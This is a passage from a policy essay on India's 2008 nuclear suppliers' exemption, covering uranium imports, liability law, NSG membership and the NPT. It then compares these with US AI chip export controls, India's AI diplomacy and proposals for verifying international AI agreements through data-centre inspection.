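| Output as a percentage of capacity | 2008–09 | 2009–10 | 2011–12 | April–July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 3 | 41 | 59 | 91 | 93 |
| Madras 1 | 38 | 49 | 64 | 75 |
| Narora 1 | 38 | 42 | 54 | 65 |
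| Kaiga 1 | 60 | 52 | 66 | 77 |
| Kaiga 3 | 23 | 58 | 64 | 77 |

The government credited new mines and mills. But four reactors, Rajasthan 3 and 4 and Kakrapar 1 and 2, also switched to imported fuel in 2010–11. They had accounted for about a quarter of the capacity running on Indian uranium, and the uranium they had used now went to the remaining reactors. The exemption therefore helped the reactors closed to inspectors as well as those open to them, because imported fuel freed Indian uranium for use elsewhere. The same substitution worried people who were estimating how many bombs India could build.

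Generation from imported uranium rose more than tenfold, from 3,704 million kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39,180 million in 2024–25. The later figure equals the output of about 4,500 megawatts running continuously for a year. India would have had some of this electricity without the exemption. The two Russian reactors at Kudankulam were supplied under a contract that predated the 1992 rule, and at 80 per cent of capacity they would supply about 14,000 million kilowatt-hours of the total. Several other reactors had switched from Indian to foreign fuel. Even so, the exemption ended a fuel shortage that had left half the fleet's capacity idle.

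India will probably need more foreign uranium in future. The government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, up from 8.78 now. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, estimates that a heavy-water fleet of 27 gigawatts would need about 5,400 tons of uranium oxide a year and that Indian mines would supply at most 30 per cent. Imports would then be about three times their recent average, and every reactor that burned imported uranium would have to be open to inspectors.

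### Hardly any reactors

The United States had also hoped to sell India at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors. Eighteen years later, India's only American reactors are still the two old ones at Tarapur, and no others are under construction. A French plan for six large reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, has not reached construction either. Russia has begun building four more at Kudankulam, but none was operable on 1 October 2026. The only foreign-built reactors that have started up in India since the exemption are the first two at Kudankulam, which didn't need it.

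American companies blamed India's law on nuclear accidents. In most countries with nuclear power, the company that runs a plant must carry insurance and pay for any accident up to a fixed limit, whoever was at fault. The firms that supplied the parts pay nothing. Victims therefore have a single company to claim from, and suppliers don't have to insure against a catastrophe at a plant they don't control.

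India departed from that model in its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. The operator still paid the victims first, up to 15 billion rupees (about $320 million at the time). But section 17(b) let the operator recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. Indian politicians had in mind Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in 1984. Many Indians thought the company had paid far too little, and an Indian court revived their anger in June 2010 by giving local managers light sentences while Parliament was debating the bill.

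Rules issued in 2011 allowed contracts to limit the operator's claim to the smaller of its own liability and the value of the contract, a loss that a reactor company could have survived. Reactor companies' lawyers worried more about section 46, which preserved other legal proceedings against the operator. They thought this might expose suppliers to unlimited claims from victims. Russia's state-owned supplier, backed by its government, carried on, but the privately owned American companies would not take the risk.

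The law was probably not the only obstacle. Westinghouse, the most likely American seller, filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after huge cost overruns on reactors in the United States, and the French project stalled over price as well as liability. Imported reactors were also more expensive than the heavy-water reactors India could build itself. If India had passed a standard liability law in 2010, it might have one or two new American reactors by now, but well under 10,000 megawatts of capacity from them.

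### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025 India replaced its liability law and its 1962 atomic energy law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The operator can no longer recover money from a supplier just because a part was defective. It can recover money only if the contract provides for it, or from a person who caused the damage on purpose. This brings India close to the usual international model. If a faulty foreign part causes an accident, the Indian operator will normally pay for the damage up to its liability limit, and the Indian state will pay beyond that.

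The act also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power stations. Private companies and joint ventures may now build, own and operate them, according to The New Indian Express's *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had not yet granted any private licences, because the rules were still in draft (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026).

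The Department of Atomic Energy published the draft rules in August and asked for comments. The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026) describes the main ones:

- An operator must hold insurance or other financial security until it has removed all used fuel from the plant's storage pool.
- Experts will review the limits on liability every five years.
- A foreign reactor design needs approval from the regulator in its country of origin, and a reactor of that design must already be running abroad.
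- One licence covers building, owning, running and dismantling a plant.
- A company may get approval in principle before it has chosen a site or a design, and can then negotiate with sellers.

The rule on foreign designs favours established models. Westinghouse's AP1000 seems to qualify, since it has American approval and already runs in the United States and China, while a small reactor that nobody has built yet would not. The act removes the obstacle that American companies complained about most, but they still have to offer a price that an Indian buyer will pay.

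### Australia's eighteen years

Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium resources, joined the consensus in 2008 but did not sell India any uranium commercially for the next eighteen years. The governing Labor Party refused to sell to countries outside the NPT until it changed its policy in 2011. Australia and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2014. On 9 July 2026 they signed the administrative arrangement needed to put it into practice, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026).

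The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026) attributes the delay since 2014 to Australian concerns about India's nuclear laws and says the SHANTI Act helped to settle them. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) puts more weight on India's absence from the NPT, which had made uranium exporters cautious. India's liability law can't be the whole explanation, since Canada and Kazakhstan sold India uranium while it was in force. Australia had also been unusually strict about tracing its uranium through every stage of use, and critics of the 2014 agreement, including a former head of Australia's safeguards office, thought India had not promised enough tracing.

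The NSG's decision permitted its members to trade with India but didn't oblige them to. Each government still had to satisfy its own parliament, voters and companies, so the exemption is less uniform than it looks. The objectors could also recover some of the influence they had lost in Vienna, because a government that wanted tighter terms could write them into its own agreement with India, though it risked losing the sale to a less demanding competitor.

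### Pakistan asks for the same

Pakistan had nuclear weapons, no NPT membership and a shortage of electricity, so it asked for the same treatment. It wanted general criteria under which any country outside the treaty could qualify. The suppliers refused, mainly because Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even Goff, who disliked the Indian exemption, told the Americans that India had been the better "nuclear citizen".

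That is a good reason for treating the two countries differently. But the exemption didn't state it as a rule, so Pakistan had no way to learn what it would have to do, or for how long, to earn the same access. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and its diplomats have repeatedly cited discrimination in India's favor. India had promised to work for that treaty as part of the deal. Pakistan also had an older reason to resist the treaty. A freeze on production would leave it with a smaller stockpile than India's, so it might have blocked the talks anyway.

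China kept selling Pakistan reactors without asking for an exemption. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma and agreed to supply a second. It later argued that this earlier cooperation also covered further sales, much as Russia had relied on its old contract for Kudankulam. The United States objected in 2010 when China announced two more reactors at Chashma, but it was in a weak position to insist on the 1992 rule because it had just opened the market to India.

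Five Chinese reactors, totalling about 3,200 megawatts, have started up in Pakistan since September 2008, all under item-specific safeguards. Pakistan has obtained more foreign reactor capacity without an exemption than India has with one. China began selling before the Indian deal and might well have continued without it, so India's exemption is at most part of the cause of these sales. A willing seller with cheap finance helped Pakistan more than an NSG exemption would have. Unlike Pakistan, India gained a choice of uranium suppliers.

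### India's bid to join the group

The exemption left India following rules that it had no part in making. In 2011 the NSG tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing so that buyers should, among other things, be members of the NPT. India objected but couldn't vote. On the day of the exemption, Kimball (2008), who directed the Arms Control Association, had expected a change like this.

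India applied for full membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. By then India already had most of the benefits of membership, as RNZ (2016), New Zealand's public broadcaster, noted, but it had no say in the rules and could not block them. As a member, India could also have blocked Pakistan's admission permanently, which was one reason Pakistan and China wanted both applications considered together.

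China has led the opposition. It argues that the group should agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT before considering individual countries. The Strategist's *Why New Zealand should back India’s bid* describes China's position as based partly on principle and partly on its relations with the United States and Pakistan. These motives are hard to separate, but it helps to compare the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. India joined all three between 2016 and 2018, and China belongs to none of them.

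StratNewsGlobal, an Indian news site, reports that New Zealand softened its position in 2025. The NSG treats adherence to the NPT, or to a similar treaty, as a factor to consider, so the site overstates the rule when it says that membership still requires signing the NPT. France took part in the group from its first years but joined the NPT only in 1992, although it was one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India was still outside the group, which now has 48 members.

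### One country or general criteria

The Carnegie Endowment (2011) published a proposal for admitting countries outside the NPT to the suppliers' group by general criteria. Among other things, an applicant would share information with the group about exports it had refused, keep a moratorium on nuclear tests, and sign the CTBT. Its ratification of the treaty would take effect automatically once the United States and China had ratified, and it could cite a nuclear test by another state in the region as grounds for leaving. These terms addressed much of India's old complaint, since India would not have been bound before two of the countries it thought privileged. But India has not signed the CTBT, so it would not have met the criteria.

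Under general criteria, unlike an exemption for a named country, every outsider knows what it must do to qualify and so has a reason to do it. Israel saw this advantage and in 2007 circulated its own suggested criteria to the suppliers. General criteria also make it harder for a powerful sponsor to win easy terms for a friend. An exemption is quicker and can take account of a country's record. By choosing one in 2008, the suppliers also avoided writing a rule that Pakistan might one day satisfy.

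But people who draft criteria usually know whom they want to admit. In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later headed the IAEA, circulated nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. Critics complained that India could claim to have met nearly all of them already, so admission would require little more of it. Grossi also proposed that an outsider admitted first should agree not to block the next one, which addressed Pakistan's main fear. The group has not adopted the proposal. India won't accept demanding criteria, but Pakistan may qualify under easy ones, which many members don't want.

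### Did the exemption harm the NPT?

On the day of the decision Kimball called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". His main argument was that it was unfair to the treaty's members, which had accepted legal duties in return for nuclear trade, while India got the trade for political promises and kept making bombs. A research paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2008) described countries in India's position as "neither fish nor fowl", because they are bound neither to disarm nor to refrain from building weapons. Goff also appealed to fairness when he told the Americans that other countries had given up nuclear programmes to join the NPT.

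The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) went further and said in a statement that the exemption violated the treaty. That is doubtful, because Article III requires safeguards on the nuclear material involved in a sale, and India's imports have them. A better charge is that the suppliers broke a political promise, since NPT members had endorsed the stricter rule in 1995.

Defenders answered that the old policy had failed. They argued that denying India uranium was never going to make it disarm, and that thirty-four years of restrictions had left most of its reactors uninspected. The exemption, they said, put more of those reactors under safeguards and committed India to the suppliers' export rules. Rice called it a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". The inspection gain is real but modest, for reasons that are clear from the list of facilities.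 The gain on exports is harder to credit to the exemption, since India already had a fairly good record and had promised in 2005 to follow the rules.

No country has left the NPT citing India's treatment as its reason, although one would expect some members to have left or demanded India's terms for themselves if the critics were right about the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, five years before India's exemption. The members' 2010 review conference called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join as states without nuclear weapons and reaffirmed that new supply arrangements should require comprehensive safeguards. Every NSG member agreed to that text less than two years after exempting India from the same requirement. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree on a final document because of disputes over, respectively, a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East and a Ukrainian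 power station under Russian occupation.

The exemption did not visibly drive any member out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It may still have made members less willing to accept new duties, such as a compulsory Additional Protocol, and Iranian officials have often cited India when complaining of double standards. This kind of harm is hard to measure, because governments that dislike an obligation will use any available argument against it. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had more right than most to feel cheated, since all three had given up nuclear weapons or programmes that might have led to them, but they were also in the group that approved the exemption.

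India is also an unattractive example to follow. It waited thirty-four years, ran its reactors at half power, and got its exemption because the United States wanted a large partner in Asia. A small country that left the NPT today would probably wait as long and still get no exemption. The calculation is different for a country large enough to be sought as a partner, and the decisions of those few countries matter most to the treaty.

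## Unequal access to advanced AI and India's position

In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into three groups for the sale of advanced AI chips and put India in the middle one. These chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs, do the calculations for training and running large AI systems. American companies design most of the best ones, so American export rules largely determine who can get them. India had spent years persuading uranium suppliers to make an exception for it, and it now depended on another technology sold on different terms to different countries.

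### The three tiers

President Biden's administration issued the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in its last days in office. Eighteen close partners of the United States could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could buy up to a limit. NPT membership made no difference, since Poland and Switzerland belong to the treaty and still faced a limit. The group of eighteen looked more like the circle of protected allies that Jaswant Singh had complained about in 1998.

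India's limit was 50,000 GPUs, according to Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, a report on a meeting of officials, executives and lawyers from both countries. The rule actually limited total computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as chips improved:

chips allowed = total computing power allowed ÷ computing power of one chip

An executive at the meeting expected the limit to fall to roughly 17,000 for the next generation of chips, which implies they would be about three times as powerful. Every country in the tier had the same basic limit, so India's 1.4 billion people had the same allowance as Luxembourg's 700,000. A separate rule stopped large American cloud companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

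The people at the meeting accepted the purpose of the rule, which was to stop chip smuggling and keep AI training out of hostile countries. But they wanted Washington to classify buyers by population, how widely they used AI and their "friendliness" to the United States. India would do well on all three measures. It was asking for a higher classification rather than equal treatment, much as it had in the nuclear negotiations of 2005.

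On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. The limit therefore never stopped India from buying chips, though it may have made some investors wait. The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. India could hope for better terms that way, but it no longer had a published rule setting out its access to chips.

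### The partnership of February 2026

India signed two agreements with the United States at the global AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The first brought it into Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026), by an Indian strategist at the National University of Singapore, describes the coalition as a practical effort to secure the quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals that chipmakers need, because China dominates the refining of many of them. The American ambassador made a broader claim, calling it "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order", according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

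The second agreement, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership, covers computing power and investment. NDTV reported that the two governments, in their joint statement, described failure to lead in AI as a greater danger to democracies than its rapid advance. In the text printed by Kerala Kaumudi, they say they want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear".

Raja Mohan thinks India and the United States need each other. No other partner can offer India as much computing power, such deep scientific research or such fast private innovation, and American companies want India's engineers and its market. Google, for example, plans to spend $15 billion on an AI centre at Visakhapatnam. He also writes that the 2025 tiers had obstructed India's efforts to train large models and that Trump was reversing this. That overstates the change, because the tiers never took effect.

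### The cut-off of June 2026

The partnership did not protect Indian users from losing access to advanced models four months later. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

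Rohit Yadav, who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, wrote about the episode while it was still going on. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026), named after one of the models, describes an order to block foreign users, including Indians. India had treated AI models like electricity, using them without asking who made them. Yadav cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States.

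Yadav wants India to use several foreign AI suppliers, subsidise computing for local work and bargain with the size of its market, which is too large for any big AI company to ignore. He does not conclude that India should build its own frontier model, one as capable as the best in the world. India lacks the computing power and a domestic advanced chip industry, and he thinks the attempt would draw money away from things India does well.

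He is probably right about the companies, but the Commerce Department made the decision in June, on national security grounds. A large market is less persuasive to an official who thinks a model is dangerous than to a firm that wants to sell it.

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a Pakistani essay published in The Express Tribune, is more pessimistic. It compares American AI policy with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted American oversight. The essay argues that decades of nuclear sanctions taught Pakistan that the United States can withdraw access to the knowledge it shares, and that an Indian hospital or a Pakistani university relying on American AI models faces the same risk. It objects most to how easily the rules change, because nobody can plan a health system around permissions that one government department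 can rewrite.

Nuclear supply is a good comparison for dependence, as India's experience with fuel for Tarapur suggests. If anything, AI users had less protection, since an Indian firm using Anthropic's models had an ordinary customer contract, while India had a thirty-year agreement between governments for Tarapur. The comparison is weaker for discrimination, because the order separated Americans from foreigners and so also affected users in Britain and Japan, which had been in the top tier in 2025.

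Buyers of uranium can keep a reserve, but nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The nearest equivalent to a reserve is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep using even if its maker later stops offering it. At the 2025 meeting, Chaudhuri and Mohanty heard strong support for keeping such models free of export controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. An Indian company can therefore protect itself fairly well against another cut-off if it is willing to use a Chinese model.

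### What India asked for

Prime Minister Narendra Modi responded indirectly five days into the cut-off, at an international session on AI led by President Macron of France. In remarks published by PMIndia, the prime minister's website, he said access to AI models that matter for cybersecurity should be "broad and inclusive". He then said, more narrowly, that "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models" so that they could protect their critical infrastructure. He also proposed common standards and testing for AI, modelled on those in civil aviation and shipping.

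The reference to democracies differs sharply from India's position in 1967, when it wanted one rule for every country. Modi suggested giving some countries, including India, better access to the strongest models than others, though he also said that no country is secure online until all are, and that the benefits of AI should reach every developing country.

Indian diplomats put more stress on equality at the UN. On 19 June, with the models still unavailable, India's ambassador told the co-chairs of a new UN scientific panel on AI that developing countries should help shape AI governance and be "not merely consumers of AI technologies" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He did not mention the cut-off. He asked the panel to give as much attention to the benefits of AI as to its risks, and to avoid prescribing policy.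 *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, from the Permanent Mission of India, includes the "primacy of Member States" in AI governance among India's goals for the General Assembly's autumn session and lists national sovereignty as one of five principles.

On 22 September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of developing countries in New York and warned that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Finland and Norway were meanwhile leading a push for international oversight of frontier AI, and Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reports that world leaders were discussing common safety standards and ways to verify them. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that on 26 September he told the General Assembly that India believed in "the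 right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". He meant that countries should decide for themselves which models to develop and how to use them.

These two aims are compatible on access, because a country with its own models is less vulnerable to being cut off from foreign ones. They would conflict over inspection, because a government that claims the right to shape its own AI can use that claim to keep inspectors out, as India did with its nuclear technology.

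The declaration from India's February summit avoids that conflict. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The text describes its measures as voluntary ten times and never mentions inspection or verification. India had asked for a treaty with balanced obligations in the 1960s, whereas this declaration treats all its endorsers equally by imposing no obligations on any of them.

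That was about as much as Washington would accept. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By this he meant that countries would build their own systems with American technology. The Pakistani essay counters that whoever grants this kind of sovereignty can also withdraw it.

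China offered developing countries an alternative in July, when President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. He also promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. India did not join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could end up isolated because many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies joined.

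India's long rivalry with China would be enough to explain the decision. A general refusal to join groups led by a great power is an unlikely explanation, because India had joined one, Pax Silica, five months earlier.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk. The BRICS leaders were meeting in New Delhi at about the same time. Their declaration recognised the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on the strongest systems, according to *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026).

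Mithun MK wrote in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer that India should support an AI pause if it was temporary and other countries could verify it. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside the leading companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more tests or a halt. He also wrote that American and Chinese companies must not be able to use a pause to preserve their lead.

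That condition is close to an old Indian argument, but in 1967 V. C. Trivedi would have accepted a freeze that kept the leaders ahead as a first step, and Mithun MK would not. Whether a pause keeps them ahead depends largely on what it restricts. If every developer must stop at the same level of capability, those behind can keep working until they reach it, which narrows the gap. If each country must stay at its present amount of computing power, the ranking stays the same. India would have good reason to accept the first kind of pause and refuse the second.

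*Ahimsa [non-violence] against extinction* (2026), in India's Business Standard, also argued that the country could not be a bystander to superintelligence. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India was not yet pushing the frontier of AI, so wider use of the technology and its consequences were a more immediate concern.

Jaishankar called in October for regulation, guardrails and a serious debate about responsibility, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026). This fell well short of endorsing a slowdown. He also said that AI was hard to compare with nuclear technology because it has so many uses and affects so many people. Two years earlier, however, he had said that AI would be as dangerous to the world as nuclear bombs once were (Kashmir Reader's *AI will be as dangerous for world as nuclear bombs once were*).

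India's refusal to join the NPT is a precedent its officials could cite, but they have made little use of it. Modi's speech in June, Parvathaneni's statement and the AI passages of the priorities paper do not mention the treaty. The reasons are fairly obvious. India has no AI treaty to refuse, and attacking nuclear inequality would be awkward now that it wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group and calls itself a responsible nuclear power.

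### Is there a closed group of rule-makers?

*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026), an essay in Time, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Guterres (2026) said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Malaysia's foreign minister told the General Assembly that developing countries could not merely host data centres while others made the decisions, according to *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (IANS, 2026).

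They are right that power over AI is concentrated, but that doesn't mean a closed group is making the rules. Several groups were working on rules by early December 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | The two governments | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and general statements about guardrails |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
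| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, including India | Cooperation on supply chains |
| WAICO | 29 founding members, without India | A headquarters and offers of training |
| New Delhi declaration | 90 countries and two organisations | Voluntary measures |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all UN members; the panel consists of independent experts | Discussion and scientific advice, with another session of the dialogue due in 2027 |

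The talks between the United States and China come closest to a closed group, because those countries' companies build the strongest systems. The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

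An Indian diplomat might see a parallel with the NPT, which took shape in 1967 as a joint American and Soviet draft that the two powers then presented to other countries. The United States and China could do the same if they agree on rules for frontier AI. They have not yet proposed a draft, and it isn't clear that they agree on enough to write one.

Neither government signed the Paris Call, which France and Canada joined on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request suggests that no such framework existed.

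No AI treaty gives a few countries special privileges, as the NPT does for its five recognised nuclear powers, but the American government can control supply. It can decide who buys the best chips and, as it showed in June, who uses the best models. It needs no other country's agreement to do so, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the consent of 45 governments to change its rules for India.

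The limits on access are real, but no international AI treaty yet obliges a country to admit inspectors. An American export licence may let American officials check how a buyer uses its chips, but only as a condition of the purchase. India's position in AI therefore resembles its nuclear position after 1974, when sellers restricted its trade, more than its position in 1968, when it faced a treaty with two classes of members. It has grounds to complain about supply, but not yet about unequal inspection.

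### The case for partnership

Many Indian analysts would rather avoid a quarrel about status. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, argues that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries and that India should manage its dependence instead. Her example is a supercomputer that a state-owned company from the United Arab Emirates has agreed to set up in India. It will perform 8 billion billion calculations a second. The project will use Emirati money and American chips, and will follow Indian rules on where the data stays.

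The arrangement spreads the risk less than it seems to, because the chips are still American. India can choose among several uranium suppliers, but it has no comparable choice of AI hardware suppliers. Joshi cites a worldwide survey of AI infrastructure projects in which Nvidia, an American company, supplied the GPUs for 52 per cent. An Indian founder quoted by Yadav said that using several suppliers gains time but not independence.

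The argument from wide adoption is stronger. Most of what India wants from AI, such as advice for farmers, teaching in regional languages and help with welfare claims, does not need the most capable model. A six-month-old model running on Indian computers would do most of this work during another cut-off. Cybersecurity is the main exception, which is probably why Modi chose it as his example. A bank defending itself with an old model is vulnerable to attackers with a new one.

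India's nuclear history also gives some support to the analysts who favour partnership. India gained access to the uranium market after three years of bargaining with Washington, having got no uranium from three decades of objecting to unequal rules. Jaishankar seems to be keeping both approaches available. On 3 December he told a technology conference in New Delhi that India needed stronger capabilities of its own and trusted partners, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). If one of those partners asks to inspect Indian data centres in return for chips, India will probably negotiate over which ones, as it did over its nuclear facilities in 2005.

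## What self-selected inspection would mean for AI data centres

If India bargained over which data centres to open to inspectors, it would be asking for something the best-known proposals for AI inspection don't offer. Most of these proposals are written with the United States and China in mind. Other countries appear mainly as buyers of chips, or as places where somebody might hide them.

### What the proposals offer other countries

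Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions. Governments would regulate their own AI companies, and an international agency would set common standards and check compliance, eventually by visiting data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. The United States and its allies would train the largest models together. Belfield does not discuss India.

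In one respect this is a better offer than the NPT made India, because a country could qualify at any time by meeting the standards, whereas India's status under the NPT depended on the date of its first nuclear test, which it could not change. Belfield still expects critics to call the arrangement an unfair divide, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent it. The reply is that American export controls already restrict buyers worldwide. That will persuade a country that can't get chips now, but it is less persuasive to India, which currently faces no numerical limit on its purchases and would have to meet a new condition.

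*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It contains a draft treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until it can be done safely. Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A government could not choose which sites to list. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. As a last resort, they could use military force against a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

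The draft's limits on training would bind the United States and China like everyone else, which addresses V. C. Trivedi's main complaint about the NPT. But those two countries would run the system. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and the council could amend the treaty without other countries' consent. Medium-sized training runs in any member country would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would need the council's consensus, so either power could block a visit to its own territory. An Indian diplomat would probably find the limits easier to accept than the vetoes. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members. They mention India in a footnote as one of the countries that built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and argue that an AI treaty could not survive even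 one such case.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading it as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other. They observe that export controls make this easier by reducing the number of governments whose participation is crucial. This means that other governments have less need for the consent of a country outside the lead if it has fewer chips.

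Some recent work gives these countries more attention. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names India as a country building significant AI capability, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for equitable and controllable access to computing power. But neither these works nor Belfield's uses India's safeguards agreement as a model for data centres, so the comparison below is an inference from that agreement, not a description of anyone's plan.

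### India's agreement, term by term

| In India's nuclear agreement | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| India lists a reactor by its own decision | The government lists a data centre | A private or foreign company often owns the site |
| Design information | Floor plan, chip types and network layout | Rival companies would value the details |
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | A count of chips and a record of their work | Inspectors can count the chips but can't see what they compute |
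| Safeguards follow plutonium out of the plant | Duties follow a trained model | A copy leaves the original in place |
| Assured fuel and a fuel reserve | Assured chips and access to models | A chip keeps working after a cut-off |
| Inspection until the plant has no nuclear use | Inspection until the site has no AI use | Chips are out of date within years |

Counting chips is much like counting fuel bundles. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

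To check what the chips have been doing, inspectors would need something like the IAEA's calculation of missing material:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

The operator would keep a register of every job. Inspectors might rerun a sample of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, which is to record a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves the building. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs correspond to that traffic. Either method is meant to leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

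The supply side of the bargain applies less well to AI chips. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries, but chips that India has already bought would keep working. Belfield argues that sellers still have leverage over buyers because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That gives the supplier power over a country's growth, but little over its existing data centres.

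This would change if suppliers built remote control into the chips. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless the other party keeps renewing a digital certificate. A country that accepted them would be more exposed to a cutoff than India ever was at Tarapur, where the fuel at least ran down gradually. A foreign company could also cut off access to its model remotely.

India would therefore want firmer promises than it got for uranium, and the other side would want to know what would happen to inspections if those promises failed. The nuclear agreement addresses this in its preamble with the undefined phrase "corrective measures". An AI agreement could specify the consequences in its main text. For example, it might keep inspectors at existing sites after a supply cut-off but release the government from its duty to list new sites.

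### Should duties follow the model?

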